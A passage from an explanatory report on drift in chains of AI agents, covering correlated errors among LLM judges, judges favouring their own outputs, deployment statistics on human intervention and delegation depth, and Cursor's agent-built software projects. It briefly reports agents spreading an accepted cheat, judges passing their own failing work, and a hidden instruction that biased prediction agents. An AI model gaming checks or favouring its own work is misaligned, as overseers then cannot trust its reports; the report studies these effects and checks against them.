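k / (1 + (k−1)·φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

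The judges in Kohli's results also tended to err in the same direction. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. Half of the wrong answers on those 51 items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the items were true contradictions. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these errors are closer to differences of judgement and resemble a disposition more than an arithmetic slip would.

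Similar failures occur in law, mathematics and science. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. On science questions without multiple-choice options, the figure was 12.7%. Voting cannot correct those failures because none of the models gave the right answer.

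*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found more support for mixing model families. They had models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's solutions, then calculated how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until its checker accepted an answer. The calculated gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the checker came from another family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a closely related model.

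Lu and colleagues' findings may differ from Gorbett and colleagues' because of who wrote the material being judged. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that neither model had written, while Lu and colleagues' models judged their own and others' solutions. A reviewer from another model family may help even if it knows little that the planner doesn't, because the planner's reasoning is less familiar to it.

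### Judges that favour their own work

A judge can favour its own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of writing met rules such as "no commas" and whether programs would pass particular tests. When an output broke a rule, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own than if an unrelated model had written it. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own failing output, but it judged 97% of those tests correctly overall, so the ratio probably compares two small error rates. On the writing rules, the preference was statistically clear for only two judges. A panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

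*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every one of its judges ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favor the kind of answer they would write themselves.

In a relay chain, such a judge is a second source of the model's defaults. Suppose the planners and the judge run on the same model, and the judge picks whichever of four drafts looks most like its own work. The plan should then move towards what that model would have proposed on its own, and move faster than it would without the judge. None of these studies tested this in a chain.

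The programming tests also suggest a simple remedy, which is to have a computer run the program and check whether it passes. This check does not favor code based on which model wrote it. When a requirement is precise enough to test this way, a company has little reason to ask a language model for an opinion.

### A check that never saw the instruction

In Wu and colleagues' experiment on mathematics students, the largest pipeline had a mechanical reviewer, a statistical model trained on student records. If its prediction of whether a student would fail matched the prediction agent's, the pipeline used the statistical model's figure. Otherwise, a judge agent decided. The hidden instruction to favour female students could reach the agents but not the statistical model.

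The table shows the bias score towards women, averaged over five language models, with and without this check. The averages for the last two rows come from the study's separate results for each model.

| Agents with the hidden instruction | Without the check | With the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agent | 0.205 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Explanation and prediction agents | 0.225 | 0.087 | 61% |
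| All agents, including the judge | 0.225 | 0.157 | 30% |

The check still removed most of the bias when both agents before the judge were biased. Its effect halved when the judge was biased too, because the disputed cases went to an agent with the same instruction. Among students on the Portuguese course, where this instruction had much less effect, the average score with every agent biased was higher with the check (0.059) than without it (0.029), though both figures are small and uncertain.

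The statistical model had a record of who really passed and failed, and the website company may not have a comparable record. A company could train a similar model on its past projects to predict how long a website should take. But if planners have padded those projects for years, the model's predictions will include the padding, and the next padded project will pass the check.

### Leans that break no rule

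Checks work best on dispositions that lead an agent to break a stated, testable requirement. A program can reject a plan that exceeds its budget or code that fails its tests. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking in mathematics and logic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

Contradictions are also fairly easy to catch, even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models each accept both the claim and its opposite, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' habit of answering yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data. In the rest, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were as consistent as correct ones would have been. A reviewer that thinks every website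 needs user interviews will also answer consistently, so checking for contradictions won't reveal its bias.

The planners' lean may not be an error, since a plan can be reasonable with or without another round of interviews. If every length from 90 to 110 days is acceptable, an honest and competent reviewer should approve them all, and the planners' dispositions will determine which one the company gets. Adding reviewers doesn't change this, because they should approve the plan too.

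The company can make some of these biases checkable by adding requirements. It could require every task in the plan to correspond to a line in the brief, which would exclude the interviews but also any good idea the brief's author forgot to include. It could also decide beforehand how long accepted plans should be on average, since the average can reveal a bias even when every plan follows the rules.

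## How long are the chains in real agent organizations?

When no reviewer has grounds to reject a slightly larger plan, the plan's growth depends on how many times agents rework it before someone goes back to the brief. The number of agents is a poor guide to this. If a coordinator gives 100 workers one task each and merges their reports, there are 200 handoffs, but no piece of work goes through more than two. A single agent that works for a week and condenses its notes whenever they get too long may hand work off to itself 50 times.

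### What counts as a handoff

Delegation is the most obvious case. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts without seeing the earlier conversation or the files the lead agent has read. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it works from a message in which the lead agent summarizes the task. The subagent then returns only a summary to the lead agent, which is another handoff.

An agent can also hand work to itself. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in many systems an agent that reaches the limit summarizes its work and continues from the summary. It loses whatever the summary leaves out, just as another agent working from that summary would. The same happens when an agent writes a memory file for its next session or rewrites a plan. A log that agents only add to is safer in this respect because a later reader can still find the first entry.

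Counts of steps or tool calls tend to overstate the length of a relay chain, often by a lot, because most of what agents do is not a handoff. An agent that opens a file or runs a test gains information and keeps what it already had.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that organizations were using or piloting. For 60 of these systems, it reports how many steps the agents take before a person intervenes. The number was ten or fewer in 68% of the 60 systems and fewer than five in 47%.

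They also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agents prepare requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is necessary and then identifying risks. Some pipelines have more than 20 subtasks, which could make a fairly long chain, but the developers had each step retrieve its own information. Pan and colleagues caution that their figures are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They collected the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks.

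Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives newer figures for Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

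People also seem to be less involved in harder work. In a sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Claude estimated these figures, and they are probably too high. Long chains are therefore most likely where people are least involved.

An agent can pause for a person without returning to the brief. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). If both plans are oversized, choosing the better one still leaves the user with an oversized plan. When people interrupted Claude, it was most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which is much closer to grounding.

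None of these figures counts handoffs, and there appears to be no public count for deployed systems. Even Anthropic, which supplies the model, can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can't reconstruct the chains those customers build.

### How deep agents may delegate

Products differ in whether a subagent can start its own subagents. Claude Code did not allow this until June 2026, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, and the first version that did had a limit of five levels. By November the default was three.

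OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the programming tool Codex, gives a default delegation depth of one level. It advises most users to keep that default because deeper delegation can lead to "repeated fan-out", which costs more and is harder to predict. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth for developers who build their own systems on its models.

| Product | Default levels below the lead agent | Default limit on agents active at once |
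|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 subagents |
| Codex | 1 | 6 threads |
| OpenAI's programming interface | No fixed limit | 3 subagents |

With three levels, a request can go through three handoffs on the way down and three on the way back. But limiting depth does not limit the length of a chain, because a lead agent can use one subagent's report to write the next subagent's task. After 30 rounds, the work has gone through 60 handoffs without going more than one level deep. How far the work drifts depends largely on whether the lead agent still has the original request or only its own summary of it.

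Some features let many agents work on a task without forming long chains. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, a script (a short program) stores the plan and intermediate results while dozens or hundreds of agents can work on one task. In one example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, an agent lists the files that need a security check, and the script sends each file to a separate agent and collects the answers. The script doesn't reword anything, and each agent reads the actual file. OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent when each step depends directly on the previous one, which is the kind of work that would otherwise form a relay chain.

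### Three large projects

In early 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, had agents build a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how the system divided the work. A root planner holds the user's instructions and writes no code. It can give part of its job to a subplanner, which can give part of that to another subplanner. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. The system ran for a week without intervention, making 10 million tool calls and, at its peak, about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

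Lin does not give the number of planning levels, but the longest chains probably formed over time rather than down the hierarchy. Planners read reports and issued new tasks all week. Agents summarized their own work when they ran out of room, and Lin's team had them rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them. The rewriting was meant to stop the agents from drifting, and it does keep notes up to date, but it also makes each version a handoff. Every worker also built on code left by earlier workers.

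Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers found such a system could mostly keep going for days without drifting from its task. Lin's account suggests that this was truer of errors than of priorities. The error rate stayed small and steady, and in a later run the agents got badly broken code working again within a few days. We would expect this if retention is below 1 for mistakes that stop a program from running.

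The choice of what to build was less stable. The instructions to implement web standards were vague, and agents worked extensively on obscure, rarely used features. They also relied on outside code that they could have written themselves, until the instructions for a later run listed what they could not use. Lin blames the instructions, and nobody measured whether the focus on obscure features grew over the week, so this is not evidence of compounding. It does fit the website example, where checking against facts corrects the estimates but does not limit the scope.

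Cursor describes one version of the system in which a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle then started fresh. Lin's team later removed the judge to keep the system simple, because the agents were following instructions reasonably well without it.

In mid-2026 Cursor used an improved system to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the tests. Planners again divided the work among workers. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents and kept a "field guide" of useful discoveries, which every new agent received. Every configuration of the new system eventually passed all the tests.

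These agents could keep going back to an unusually complete manual, but it didn't specify how long the program should be. With the same models, the older system wrote 19,013 lines and passed 97% of the tests, while the new one wrote 4,645 and passed them all. The extra code probably came from poor coordination, since planners in the older system sometimes built the same thing twice without knowing it. The new system's field guide is the part most like a relay chain. It had a fixed number of lines, so once it was full, agents had to cut or shorten old entries to add new ones.

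The third project rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* puts the job at 750,000 lines in 11 days, with 99.8% of the existing tests still passing. According to The Decoder, 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work. A translation like this needs few handoffs for each file because an agent can work from the original program and compare each new file with the old one. For similar jobs, Anthropic suggests converting each file in its own isolated copy and then verifying the result.

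### Returning to the brief every 20 handoffs

Suppose the website plan goes through 1,000 handoffs, each agent adds one day, and agents keep everything they inherit. If no one resets the plan to the brief, it ends up 1,000 days over. If someone resets it completely after every 20 handoffs, the project becomes 50 separate chains of 20, and the plan is never more than 20 days over. The effective chain length stays at 20 however long the project continues.

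Real returns rarely remove all of the accumulated excess. If each one removes a share r, the excess just before each return levels off at 20/r days. The table shows the excess just before the fiftieth return.

| Share of the excess removed at each return | Days over the brief |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 10% | 199 |
| 0% | 1,000 |

Even a careless return helps a lot if it affects every part of the plan, but a return that misses the same thing every time is much worse. Suppose nine tenths of each added day goes to building pages, which the brief lists, and one tenth to user interviews, which it doesn't mention. After every 20 handoffs, someone compares the pages with the brief and removes all the excess pages but none of the interviews. The pages never run more than 18 days over. The interviews reach 100 days after 1,000 handoffs and keep growing. Just before the last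 return, the plan is therefore 118 days over, compared with 22 when each return removed 90% of all the excess.

The effective chain length is 20 for the pages but still 1,000 for the interviews, so reporting one length for the whole project can hide the part that drifts.

Claude Code has an example of an incomplete return. Most subagents load the project's standing instructions when they start, but the two built-in ones for exploring code and researching a plan skip them to save time and money. If those instructions limit the website to twelve pages, the planning subagent won't receive that limit unless the lead agent includes it when delegating the task. The lead agent still has the instructions when it reads the results, so it can correct the plan then. Anthropic considers this enough for most rules and advises users to restate any that a subagent must follow.

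### Are short chains safe?

If a weak lean becomes noticeable only after dozens of handoffs without a return, most of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey have chains too short for that to happen. Even with full retention, the lean in the website example exceeds the noise only after 25 handoffs, and many of the steps in the survey are probably not handoffs.

However, Li and colleagues' judgement chains became more lopsided within four agents and levelled off early, and in Vaid's experiments a single accepted cheat changed what most agents did. Limiting chains to five handoffs would have prevented neither result. These results also don't support the argument about long chains, because adding more handoffs isn't what drives the effect if the first few agents produce most of it. What each agent reads, such as everyone's earlier reasoning or a colleague's successful cheat, probably matters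 more.

Short runs can also join into a long chain. Suppose a company plans 200 websites a year with a five-step workflow, and each run ends by updating the template that the next run starts from. The template would go through 200 revisions in a year, but a survey would record only five steps, and the figures on turn lengths would not reveal the chain either. Claude Code already lets users give a subagent memory that lasts across sessions, which could link runs in a similar way.

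Human firms give some sense of scale. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) reports that no US company at the time of the research had more than ten levels of hierarchy or a million employees. Ten levels means nine handoffs from top to bottom. In Williamson's model, if each handoff lost a tenth of the owner's intention, 39% would reach the lowest level.

Canbäck used the number of levels in a firm as a measure of how much communication gets distorted, and expected firms with more levels to grow more slowly. Among large US manufacturers, the number of levels had no statistically significant effect on growth, although its link with lower profits went in the expected direction. Firms evidently manage with several levels, perhaps because employees also learn about the work from customers, colleagues and written records. A default Claude Code organization has at most four levels,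 counting the lead agent. But chains also extend over time, as when a firm passes budgets and templates from one year to the next, and agents could make as many revisions in an afternoon as a firm does in decades.

### What would make chains longer

Chains would lengthen if agents could delegate more freely, people intervened less often, or more work carried over between sessions. There are signs of the first two. Codex used to start subagents only when a user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer mode in which Codex can start them whenever it judges that delegation would help, although depth limits still apply.

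New Claude Code users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which works better for catching a sudden mistake than for noticing a plan that grows by one day at a time.

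Agents are also working on longer tasks. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running work by agents. METR, which tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. The length of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

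Longer tasks don't necessarily mean longer chains. A model capable of a task that takes a person 16 hours might finish it in one session with the brief in its context, where weaker models would have needed several handoffs. Anthropic also notes that faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns, so turn length doesn't reliably measure even how much work an agent does alone. The deployment data show that, at the extremes, agents are working longer with fewer interruptions, but we can't tell from them whether work is going through more handoffs between returns to the brief.

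Developers could use their own logs to measure how long these chains are. Lin's team recorded every message between agents and the time it was sent, so they could replay a whole session. A developer with similar records could trace each change back to the last time an agent read the original instructions and count the handoffs in between.
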